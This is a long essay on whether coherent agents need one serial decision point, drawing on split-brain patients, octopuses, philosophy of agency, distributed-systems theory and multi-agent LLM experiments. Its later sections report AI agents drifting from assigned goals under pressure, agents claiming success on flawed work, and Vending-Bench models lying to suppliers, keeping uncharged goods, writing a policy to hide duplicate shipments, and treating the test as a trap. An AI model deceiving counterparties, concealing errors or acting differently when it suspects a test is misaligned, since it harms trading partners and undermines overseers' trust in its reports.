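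*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) is a joint review by researchers from both sides of the argument. They agree that patients can detect and locate a flash anywhere in view and report it with either hand or in words, but they disagree about why. Information might cross beneath the cortex, or each hemisphere might use its partial control of the arm on its own side. The hemispheres might also pass signals through the body, for example when a slight eye movement reveals where something appeared. In one experiment, a patient saw a digit on the left and guessed aloud what it was, while his left hand pointed up or down to correct the guesses, until he named the right digit.

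De Haan and colleagues also propose a direct test of agency. A patient would freely pick one of four options by imagining something specific, and a scanner would decode the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two choices were unrelated, the patient would have two decision-makers. Asking what patients can name or point to doesn't settle this, because two agents could share information and a single agent could be missing some.

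The most recently tested patients look more divided. Bekir and colleagues tested three Germans whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. When the experimenter touched a finger on one of patient TJ's hands, he could indicate the spot with the same hand on 26 of 26 trials, but with the other hand on only 4 of 30. Some of the other evidence is weak. Patient NR named three of five objects held in his left hand, which counts as chance performance mainly because there were so few trials.

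The two camps still disagreed at a symposium in March 2026. In the abstracts, from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), de Haan again reported that two patients could respond to either side of their visual field with either hand or in words, even on trials where they felt confident. Michael Miller's team had given some of the German patients a version of Pinto's task while tracking their eyes, and found no sign of unified control. The three German patients with complete cuts in the published study were tested 6 to 34 months after their operations. Patients in the older studies often had many years to learn ways around the damage, so both groups of researchers could be right about their own patients.

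Bekir and colleagues also tested BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of callosum at the back. They expected his hemispheres to share only visual information, but he passed every test, including those for touch and language. Scans reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* support the idea that a small remnant can be enough to integrate the hemispheres. BT had about six years to recover. MS also kept the back of her callosum, but her hands still worked against each other for months, so recovery time probably matters as well as the surviving fibres.

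### Other things that hold a patient together

Even patients with complete cuts have one body, and both hemispheres depend on the same eyes and stomach. The hands are one of the few places where a conflict could show. Lower brain structures also give the hemispheres shared timing and probably shared states such as sleepiness and alarm. Bekir and colleagues point out that these structures were intact in all four of their patients, yet only BT could pass detailed information between hemispheres. But keeping goals aligned may not take much detail, since even a crude "stop" signal could prevent many conflicts.

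The hemispheres also share a past. Someone who has the operation at 49, as TJ did, has spent 49 years acquiring one set of habits, plans and attachments, and each hemisphere probably keeps much of it. Two decision-makers with the same history would often want the same thing without communicating, and copies of one AI model start with a similar advantage.

These explanations make it hard to attribute the patients' coherence to any single mechanism, and the evidence is limited. Six people account for much of the older research, and the operation has become quite rare, according to UC Santa Barbara. The patients' severe epilepsy may have reorganised their brains before surgery. Although patients and their families describe ordinary lives, de Haan and colleagues note that nobody has observed their behaviour outside the laboratory systematically or in much detail.

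### What an octopus leaves to its arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. In *Control of Octopus Arm Extension by a Peripheral Motor Program* (2001), Sumbre and colleagues cut an arm's nerve connection to the brain and then stimulated the arm. It extended almost exactly as an intact animal's arm does, with a bend travelling towards the tip. The brain therefore only has to start and aim a reach, and the arm can control the details.

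An octopus's suckers grip nearly anything, yet its eight arms don't get tangled. Nesher and colleagues showed how octopuses avoid this in a 2014 study of amputated arms, which stay active for about an hour. The suckers gripped other objects and a skinned octopus arm, but not octopus skin, so something in the skin seems to block the grip on contact. With this local rule, the arms avoid a whole class of conflicts without needing a queue or a central decision. Living octopuses sometimes gripped amputated arms anyway, so the brain can apparently override the rule.

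The brain can also guide a single arm. Gutnick and colleagues (2011) built a transparent maze in which an octopus had to reach through a tube into one of three compartments. The arm left the water on the way, so it couldn't find the food by taste. The octopus had to look for the marked compartment and steer its arm there, and six of seven learned to do it.

Philosophers disagree about whether an octopus is one agent or several. In *Other Minds* (2016), Peter Godfrey-Smith compares its brain to a conductor whose players are inclined to improvise. Evidence that the arms pursue conflicting goals is mostly anecdotal. Sy Montgomery's *The Soul of an Octopus* (2015) mentions octopuses in an unfamiliar tank that sent some arms towards food while their other arms seemed to cower in a corner. The arms may have been pursuing conflicting goals, or each octopus may have been cautiously holding on to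 its shelter while it reached for food.

Octopuses are good evidence that an agent can hunt, hide and solve problems without controlling every movement centrally. They are much weaker evidence that an agent can do without a serial bottleneck, because the brain that aims the arms might have one. Timing an octopus as it made separate choices with two arms would help to settle whether it does. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, so the result would reveal little about human brains. But if neither choice delayed the other and the arms still served the same goals, the octopus would be a counterexample to the claim that every coherent agent needs a bottleneck.

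## Philosophical and formal arguments about whether one agent needs one decision point

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that sharing a body makes mental parts into one agent. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that the agent has a single decision point, let alone a serial bottleneck. Most arguments from philosophers and mathematicians have a similar gap.

### One body and one life

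Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) responds to Derek Parfit's argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next. Korsgaard looks instead for a practical reason to regard someone as one person. If the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do and sent the limbs contradictory orders, neither half would get anything done. The halves have to agree because they have only one body to act with.

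Deliberation adds another kind of unity. People choosing between desires think of themselves as standing above those desires, with reasons for acting on one of them, rather than waiting to see which is strongest. Having such reasons means identifying with some principle or way of choosing. Most things worth choosing also take time. Somebody who wants a career or a friendship needs the cooperation of whoever will occupy their body next year. On this view, someone is one continuing person because they have one life to lead, not the other way round.

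None of this requires much machinery. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which citizens form by adopting a way to settle conflicts and treating certain decisions as authoritative. A state's officials all work at the same time. She also accepts that two people who communicate can become a single agent for some activity, and that with different technology the basic unit of action might not be a human body. Her argument requires an agent to settle its conflicts, and those are few if it drives fifty delivery vans that rarely get in each other's way. Nor does the deliberative standpoint have to belong to one process. Judges in different courtrooms apply the same law at the same time. (They sometimes apply it differently, which is one reason for appeal courts.)

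Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains how choices stay coherent over time. Someone who decides on Monday to catch Friday's three o'clock train stops treating Friday afternoon as open. The plan raises further questions, such as how to get to the station, and rules out options that don't fit, such as a meeting across town at half past two. People need plans partly because they can't reconsider everything at every moment, and partly because their later selves and other people need something to rely on. An agent with enormous computing power could reconsider more often, but its later selves and others would need to rely on its plans just as much.

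Bratman's demand for consistent plans gives a reason for something serial, but only for the step of checking the plan and adding to it. Any number of threads can check ideas against one plan at the same time, but two that add to it at the same time can create a conflict. For example, if both find Friday at four free on the calendar and each books something, each booking fits the plan as it stood but conflicts with the other. The thinking that leads up to a booking can still happen in parallel.

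### A story told afterwards

Minsky (2005), in *Part IV. Consciousness*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, argues that the impression of having a single train of thought is misleading. This impression leads many people to believe in a single inner decision-maker. Parts of the mind run at different speeds, and the information each has about the others is always slightly out of date. When people recount their thoughts, they have to pick pieces from several streams and arrange them into a story. The chapter quotes Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne, who hold that the brain has no definitive stream of consciousness, only parallel contents that it keeps revising. Dennett developed this idea as the "multiple drafts" model in *Consciousness Explained* (1991).

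In the 1970s, a split-brain patient gave Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux an example of such a story. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. His right hand picked out a picture of a chicken, and his left hand a picture of a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the snow. A fluent account of one's reasons is therefore weak evidence that a single process made the decisions, and a speaker can fail to notice that the account doesn't match the actions.

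The queue is still real, because psychologists found it by timing responses, not by asking people how their thoughts felt. Minsky agrees that high-level thinking is mostly serial, and suggests that the brain's machinery for planning evolved too recently for people to have several copies of it. An agent that can copy its planner wouldn't have that limit. The same chapter describes a "B-brain", which watches the part of the mind that deals with the world and interrupts it when, for instance, it keeps repeating itself. A monitor like this could keep an agent on course without making its choices, but it would need good judgement. One of Minsky's imaginary students worries that a B-brain might stop him halfway across a road because he had repeated the same leg movements too many times.

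Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT that had no central planner. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he describes Herbert, which wandered through offices collecting drinks cans. One process steered the robot until it was facing a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's own process detected that the wheels had stopped and extended the arm. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so people could also hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

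Herbert shows that sensible, purposeful behaviour doesn't require a central decision. But the robot had one job, and its designers had settled most of its conflicts by wiring some processes to override others. An agent that takes on new goals as it runs can't rely entirely on priorities fixed in advance, so it needs some way to change the priorities of all its parts together.

### Choosing as if with one set of preferences

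Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea might pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. After three swaps, they would have the drink they started with and three pence less. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out a more general argument that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be offered a series of trades that guarantees a loss. On this argument, highly capable AI systems are unlikely to be so easy to exploit, so they should behave as if they maximise expected utility. The argument constrains what an agent chooses but not how it reaches those choices, so a slow serial calculation, a parallel search and a printed table of answers would all satisfy it if they led to the same choices.

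It still matters for agents with many threads. Suppose one thread will sell a share for anything above $10, while another will pay anything below $12. An outsider can buy the share from the first thread for $10.50, sell it to the second for $11.50, and repeat. The agent loses a dollar each time, although each thread's own preferences are consistent. To prevent this, the threads have to agree on what a share is worth. They can do that by using the same price list, without having to act one at a time.

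Perhaps an agent doesn't even need one set of preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considers a committee that makes a trade only if no member objects. Nobody can lead such a committee round in a circle and take its money, because at some step at least one member would have to accept a loss. Yet the committee may have no utility function. Suppose David and John share a pizza and rate the toppings like this:

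| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better than either. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which is impossible when pepperoni has more utility than mushroom.

An argument from Nate Soares later changed Wentworth's mind, and he wrote *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with David Lorell. In its example, John and David choose a pizza together, and each can veto a change of topping. John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would gain. They would do better to sign a contract in advance in which each gives up one veto. John loses 1 point on the first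 swap while David gains 2, and David loses 1 on the second while John gains 2, so each ends up a point better off. Because one swap might come up more often than the other, the contract uses random numbers to decide which promises take effect. With this contract, the pair rank the toppings as one person would.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees like this tend to turn into a single utility maximiser. They list gaps in the argument, including that members who expect different offers might not agree on a contract. Whichever of the two essays is right, the committee is a poor example of an agent without a decision point. Its members can decide in parallel, but every trade has to pass one vote. Markets, which *Why Subagents?* also discusses, are a better example. Traders deal in pairs at the same time, and nobody else has to approve a trade that doesn't involve their property.

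### One policy for many members

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members share a goal but have different information. Each member i observes something, yᵢ, and follows a rule, aᵢ, for what to do about it. The best set of rules is the one that maximises

E[u(a₁(y₁), …, aₙ(yₙ), x)]

Here x is the state of the world, u is the team's payoff, and E means the average.

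Suppose two vans share a loading bay. Each hour, each van has a 50% chance of having a parcel to collect, and neither knows about the other's parcels. A collection earns the team 10 points, but if both vans turn up, they block each other and the team loses 10. If each van goes whenever it has a parcel, the team averages 2.5 points an hour. If only the first van ever uses the bay, the team averages 5, which is the best it can do without communicating. If the first van also sends a one-word message about whether it is coming, the second can use the bay when it is free, and the average rises to 7.5. The message is worth sending if sending it deducts less than 2.5 points.

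A team can act on one jointly optimal policy while its members decide separately and simultaneously. But something has to choose the members' decision rules jointly, even if only once, before the work begins. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that no efficient method can find the best rules in every case, even for a team of two, when the members must act over many steps.

The vans' message also has to mean the same thing to both of them, which is less certain when the members are language models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the meaning of their messages can drift over several rounds without an obvious error in any one message. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much worse agents perform when information is divided between them. Its tasks, such as finding the shortest path, are easy for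 one agent that has all the facts. The researchers split the facts between two agents so that neither can solve the task alone, then compare the pair's score with the single agent's. The two may also describe the same place in different coordinates, so part of the drop in performance comes from having to work out what the other means.

### Two threads and a hundred dollars

Two threads of one agent share $100, and each is about to spend $60. Both check the balance, see enough money, and buy. They have now spent $120, although each acted correctly on the balance it saw. The records may also be wrong. If each thread subtracts $60 from the $100 it saw, it records a balance of $40, when the account is $20 overdrawn. This kind of overwriting is easy to produce with AI agents. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time and silently overwrote each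 other in all 20 trials.

One remedy is a lock, which lets only one thread at a time check the balance and spend from it. Another is to split the budget in advance.

| Arrangement | Total spent | Who waits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | $120 | Nobody | The agent overspends |
| Lock on the budget | $60 | The second thread to arrive | The money goes to whichever thread is first |
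| $50 each in advance | $0 | Nobody | Neither thread can afford its purchase |
| $60 and $40 in advance | $60 | Nobody | Someone must know beforehand which purchase matters more |

The lock is a serial bottleneck, but it can be very small. A thread could hold it for a millisecond to reserve $60, then spend an hour shopping while other threads shop with their own reservations. Like the human queue, though, a lock may let the less important task go first.

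If the threads are collecting documents instead, they need neither a lock nor a split. Each adds what it finds to a shared folder, which ends up with the same contents whatever order they work in. If both find the same document, they waste some effort but do no harm. But a small change to the goal, such as letting the agent buy only ten documents, can mean that each thread again needs to know what the other has done.

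Database engineers have long dealt with such conflicts by requiring serialisability, which means that the result must match what some one-at-a-time order would have produced. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, show that this is sufficient for correctness but often more than an application needs. They ask programmers to state the rules the data must obey, such as "no balance below zero", and then check whether changes made separately could break a rule when the database merges them. Two separate withdrawals could together overdraw an account, for example, while two people can share the same social media post without breaking any rule. In a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesaler's orders, ten of the twelve rules could be kept without coordination. By coordinating only where necessary, their system processed orders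 25 times as fast as the previous best result.

Serialisability also assumes that each piece of work is correct by itself. It stops threads with compatible goals from interfering with each other but, like Python's lock, it can't resolve conflicts between the goals themselves.

### What needs coordination

According to the CALM theorem, machines working in parallel can reach a consistent result without waiting for one another if and only if new information never forces them to take back a conclusion. Programs with this property are called monotonic. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured the result in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved a version of it.

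*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) illustrates it with two similar-looking problems. The first is detecting a deadlock, in which two processes are each waiting for the other. A machine that finds such a circle can report it immediately, because no later information will remove it. The second is deciding when to delete an object from memory because nothing refers to it any more. One machine may find no references to the object while another machine has one, so it has to check with all the others before deleting anything. "We have this document" is like the deadlock because it stays true as more documents arrive, whereas "There is enough money for me" is like the unused object because another thread's purchase can make it false.

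Programmers can sometimes redesign a task so that less of it needs coordination. For example, an online shop can keep one growing list of items added to a basket and another of items removed, so that removing an item adds a record instead of retracting an earlier one. The shop's servers can combine these lists in any order. Only the checkout still needs care, because a removal that arrives after payment is too late. Even there, the customer's browser can send a list of all the changes it has made, and each server can wait until it has received them.

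*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with more than one acceptable result. Suppose three people vote for A or B. After two votes for A, any machine can announce the winner without waiting for the third. After one vote each, it can safely announce that nobody has a majority yet, since a later result would only add to that statement. But closing the poll at that point would rule out a winner for good. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable decision a commitment, and shows that the purpose of coordination is to enforce commitments. In a well-designed system, an early stage makes all the commitments that later stages depend on, so those stages can run without coordination.

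The formal work comes closest to supporting a single decision point for commitments such as payments, deletions and promises. An agent could pass all of these through one small stage and do everything else in parallel. But commitments that can't affect each other, such as those about a budget and those about a loading bay, could go through separate stages.

### Language models as a distributed system

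*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) applies the CALM theorem to organisations and teams of AI agents. Ju classified 48 of 65 common business workflows as needing either no coordination or only a fixed sequence. The other 17 all involved dividing something finite, such as money, staff or stock. These counts depend on how one breaks a workflow into parts. When Ju reclassified ten workflows under different assumptions, three changed category, two because the new version split the shared resource in advance.

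Ju then gave ten tasks to teams of three to five agents, using three language models. Without coordination, the teams produced valid results in 60% to 100% of runs on the six tasks that were safe according to the theory. They produced no valid results on the four tasks with a shared limit, such as five divisions drawing on $50 million. An orchestrator that reconciled the requests fixed most of these failures, but coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens. The complete failure without coordination is not very surprising, since each agent worked from its own part of the task and nobody adjusted the total. An agent that knew the limit and the number of colleagues could have asked for an equal share.

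Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested teams of up to five agents on sets of twenty programming tasks. In one experiment the researchers assigned the tasks beforehand, and in the other the agents divided up the work themselves. Agents in the self-organised teams edited the same files at the same time, overwrote each other's work, and started tasks whose prerequisites weren't ready. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned tasks. They worked at a median of 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, while the teams with assigned tasks reached 1.36 times.

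Mieczkowski and colleagues describe this as an advantage of centralised teams, but in the assigned teams somebody had divided the work sensibly before it started, much like splitting the $100 in advance, and no controller approved each step. The result is good evidence for settling conflicts beforehand, but weak evidence on whether a team needs a bottleneck while it works. Assignment also had a drawback, because a fast agent couldn't take over a slow one's tasks. Some delays come from the task itself, however the team is organised. Under Amdahl's law, if half the work has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can at most double the speed.

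Dividing up the work isn't always enough. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on a live group of servers. One had to repair every service running a faulty version of some software, and the other had to make a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the second copied its service before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the copy still contained the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the good version. The second agent had acted on information that was about to go out of date. A rule about who may change what wouldn't have helped, because the agents never changed the same thing.

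Locks can prevent this, but they suit language models poorly because an agent may hold one for minutes while it thinks. On ten tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to cause conflicts, agents with locks were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one at a time, and they often waited for each other in a circle. Agents with no coordination passed 13% of trials. The researchers' system fixes an order at the start but lets all the agents run at once. When one agent changes something that another has read, the system notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. Software undoes and reapplies any changes that happened in the wrong order. This system came within 5% of the correctness of one-at-a-time work and was 1.4 times as fast.

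The agents therefore got nearly the same results as a serial process without running serially. The guarantee depends on their judgement, though, since an agent that wrongly dismisses a notification continues with an outdated plan. Lyu and colleagues found that in 5% of trials with a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

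## Tests of whether single-threaded AI agents keep their goals

Researchers have tested many single-threaded AI agents on long tasks, and some lost their goals, so one serial thread isn't sufficient to keep goals coherent. But none of the tests compares an agent that acts through one thread with one that acts through several, so they can't show whether a serial bottleneck is necessary or useful.

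Defenders of the bottleneck view could reply that a language model's working memory is too large to count as a real bottleneck. They could then still claim that small capacity matters, but not that doing one thing at a time is enough to keep goals coherent.

### A fund manager under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave the agent a goal in its opening prompt, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months, in which the agent could check prices and trade stocks. Some stocks served its goal and others served a rival goal, such as profit, so its trades showed which goal it was following.

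The researchers then pushed the agent towards the rival goal without telling it to switch. The agent read news articles about the fund struggling while its competitors did well, received unhappy emails from stakeholders, and had to deal with distracting technical questions. Once it began to shift towards the rival goal, it saw articles praising the fund's strategy. Blunt demands worked less well than appeals to the agent's training to be helpful, such as an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

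Arike and colleagues measured drift as the share of its budget that an agent spent on the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it spent on them under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% is a drift of 0.2, and the maximum is 1. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted, scoring between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. Some of this may have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a real fund manager should probably listen to stakeholders. When the prompt told the models to pursue only their own goal and ignore the other, the drift nearly disappeared.

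In a harder version, the agent had to make money first, then notice for itself when the fund had grown to a certain size and return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, and even after 64 steps (over 90,000 tokens) its only lapse was keeping a few stocks it should have sold. The other models also did worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

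The agents still had access to the original goal, which stayed in their context throughout. Distance from the goal explained little of the drift, since most of it disappeared when the researchers replaced the money-making phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift returned when they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, and it increased as they added more strings. Arike and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that agents drift by copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But an agent that copies random strings can't trade at all, which counts as maximum drift even though the agent isn't pursuing a rival goal. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents imitate their past behaviour more strongly than it supports the claim that this imitation makes them change goals.

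If imitation does cause drift, a serial thread can make it worse, because each decision becomes part of the text that shapes the next one. After pursuing profit for 32 steps, an agent has 32 examples of that behavior to imitate.

The agents' stated goals drifted along with their actions, so an overseer who asked about them would have learned something useful. When the researchers asked at the end of the hardest runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most of its runs.

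### Taking over another model's run

Newer models resist the same pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with GPT-4o mini and five newer models, two of which they tested both with and without a chain of thought. The goal was profit, and they measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

Here S is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total budget. An agent with $80 in the right stocks and $20 in the wrong ones scores 0.2, and it can return to zero by selling the wrong ones. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models' scores stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

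Then the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Their context contained the original goal, followed by 30 steps of bad decisions. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without a chain of thought mostly drifted further. Models that wrote a chain of thought resisted drift better, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, typically identified the right goal and then struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

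Some of this apparent drift came from a misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. But even with the clearer prompt, most models that took over a run with a 32-step temporary goal invested new money correctly while leaving the old holdings unchanged. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the opening prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This looks more like inertia than drift, since they stuck to the goal they had started with. Inertia would also explain why models continue another model's bad run. If an agent keeps doing whatever it has been doing, whether it seems to keep its goal will depend on whether its earlier actions served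 that goal.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while patients died and administrators sent messages urging it to treat the sickest first. Many people would consider drift from this goal an improvement. Most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. In the trading simulation, the inherited drift under pressure came from a single GPT-4o mini run, so other runs might be easier or harder to recover from.

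All these agents worked through a single thread, yet their drift ranged from zero to nearly complete. The model, the wording of the prompt and the earlier decisions in the context all made a large difference.

### Different mistakes on different runs

Agents can also be inconsistent from one run to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

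error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the error.

In coding tasks, each automatic test of the model's code counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose a model passes one test in nine of ten runs. Its average score is 0.9, which is 0.1 below a perfect score, so bias² is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The error is the sum of the two, 0.10, and error-incoherence is the variance's share of it, 0.09 / 0.10 = 90%.

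| Runs passed | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

With a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that nearly always succeeds is scored as highly incoherent and one that always fails is scored as perfectly coherent. The measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, so a model can have a high incoherence score and still make very few errors.

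Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but clearly less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

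Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a lot to infer from experiments that compared separate runs, because goal coherence concerns what an agent does within a run. An agent could fix a bug differently in two runs while pursuing the same goal in both. And an agent that abandoned its goal in every run because of the same complaining email would still have low error-incoherence. Many of the tasks were also multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer often reflects missing knowledge.

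Even the difference between long and short attempts has another possible explanation. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument could make several plausible. The answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that random errors build up over a sequence of steps unless something corrects them, though they didn't test this. They did test one correction, averaging several of o4-mini's answers to science questions. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging four cut it to a quarter. The answers don't depend on each other and could be generated at the same time, so parallel runs with one combining step can be more consistent than a single run. The method works for answers but not for most actions, such as sending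 an email, because they can't be averaged once they've been taken.

### Keeping the commitment outside the model

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) argues that goal drift is at least two different failures. In commitment drift, the agent's intention drops out of its later contexts. In binding drift, the agent still has the intention but loses track of which object it concerns, like someone who remembers to water a plant but waters the wrong one.

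Arjmandi built an agent for games whose rules the player has to discover. Language models interpret changes on the screen, suggest goals and hypotheses, and choose actions, but their outputs are only proposals. The Executive, a program in ordinary code, controls what the agent believes. It accepts a hypothesis only if the agent recorded a prediction before acting and the prediction came true. A language model's claim of success does not count as evidence that the agent succeeded.

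Experimenters can separately switch off two parts of the agent, a store that holds the current plan, which the agent consults before acting, and a display that puts each goal next to its object at a fixed place in every prompt. To measure drift when the store is off, the software works out the plan that the full system would have made, hides it from the agent, and checks whether the agent's actions match it.

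The agent never abandoned the plan when the store was on, with or without the display, but it abandoned the plan at essentially every step when only the store was off. Arjmandi found no binding errors in any version where they could be measured. In four runs with both parts off, the agent never formed a useful hypothesis, so there was no plan to compare its actions with.

The result for the store is weaker than it sounds. An agent that can't see a plan is unlikely to reproduce its exact steps, but it may still have been pursuing the same goal in another way. The main comparison also used only one game and three runs per version, and one of the runs without the store gave no abandonment score. No version completed a level in 52 runs, so following the plan may not have been very useful. The Executive's own code tracked which object each action had reached and caught the misses, which is a simpler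 explanation for the lack of binding errors.

Any improvement came from the stored commitment and the code that made the agent consult it, because every version had the serial loop and the Executive, including the one that ignored the plan. The stored commitment serves the function that Bratman gives to plans. Several threads could in principle consult it, although Arjmandi didn't try this.

### A year of running a vending machine

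In the original Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, every model had runs that went badly wrong. According to The Decoder, the agent typically believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, then got stuck in a loop or gave up. This happened regardless of how much text the model could read at once.

Current models are far steadier. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, negotiating by email, restocking and handling refund requests. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, hundreds of times as many as the longest stock-trading runs. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and the top models tended to use their tools at a steady rate all year without getting worse. So an agent can keep pursuing its goal for a very long time without parallel threads.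 But Andon Labs also provides tools for notes and reminders, which may matter as much as doing one thing at a time.

The final balance measures business skill as well as coherence, and newer models don't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than its predecessor, Opus 5, which averaged $11,182. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), says Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November. Fable 5.2 recalled details of a paper about the test and suspected all year that the business wasn't real. When a supplier went bankrupt, it treated this as a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Such suspicion lowers the balance, as forgetting an order does, but it is a different kind of failure.

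Models that earn a lot can also be dishonest. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol, which earned more than any model except Astra, lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Astra never lied, so deception wasn't necessary for a high score. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes, so stored commitments can evidently keep an agent's misconduct consistent too.

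## AI agents built with and without a central controller

To test whether a bottleneck is necessary, researchers need agents that do several things at once, some with a central controller and some without. In *Project Sid* (2024), Altera, a company that builds AI agents, argued on engineering grounds for a controller. Its agents operate in the video game Minecraft. Each has about ten modules that run at the same time, including ones for talking, remembering, setting goals and acting, so an agent can dodge a threat without first finishing a plan.

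The drawback is that the modules can disagree. In the report's example, an agent called Bob asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby's talking module replies "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. To prevent this, Altera has a single module, the Cognitive Controller, make all high-level decisions. It receives a narrowed summary of the other modules' information and broadcasts each decision to many of them. The talking module must then produce speech that matches the decision.

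The design combines a single decision point, broadcast and small capacity, but only the first two are there for coherence. Limiting the controller to a narrow summary keeps it focused on relevant information and lets the designers choose what it sees. To make an agent sociable, for example, they can ensure that social information always gets through. *Project Sid* also mentions a simpler way to keep an agent's words and actions consistent, which is to generate both in one call to the language model. Altera rejects this because it wouldn't scale to an agent that also has to coordinate its gaze, face and limbs.

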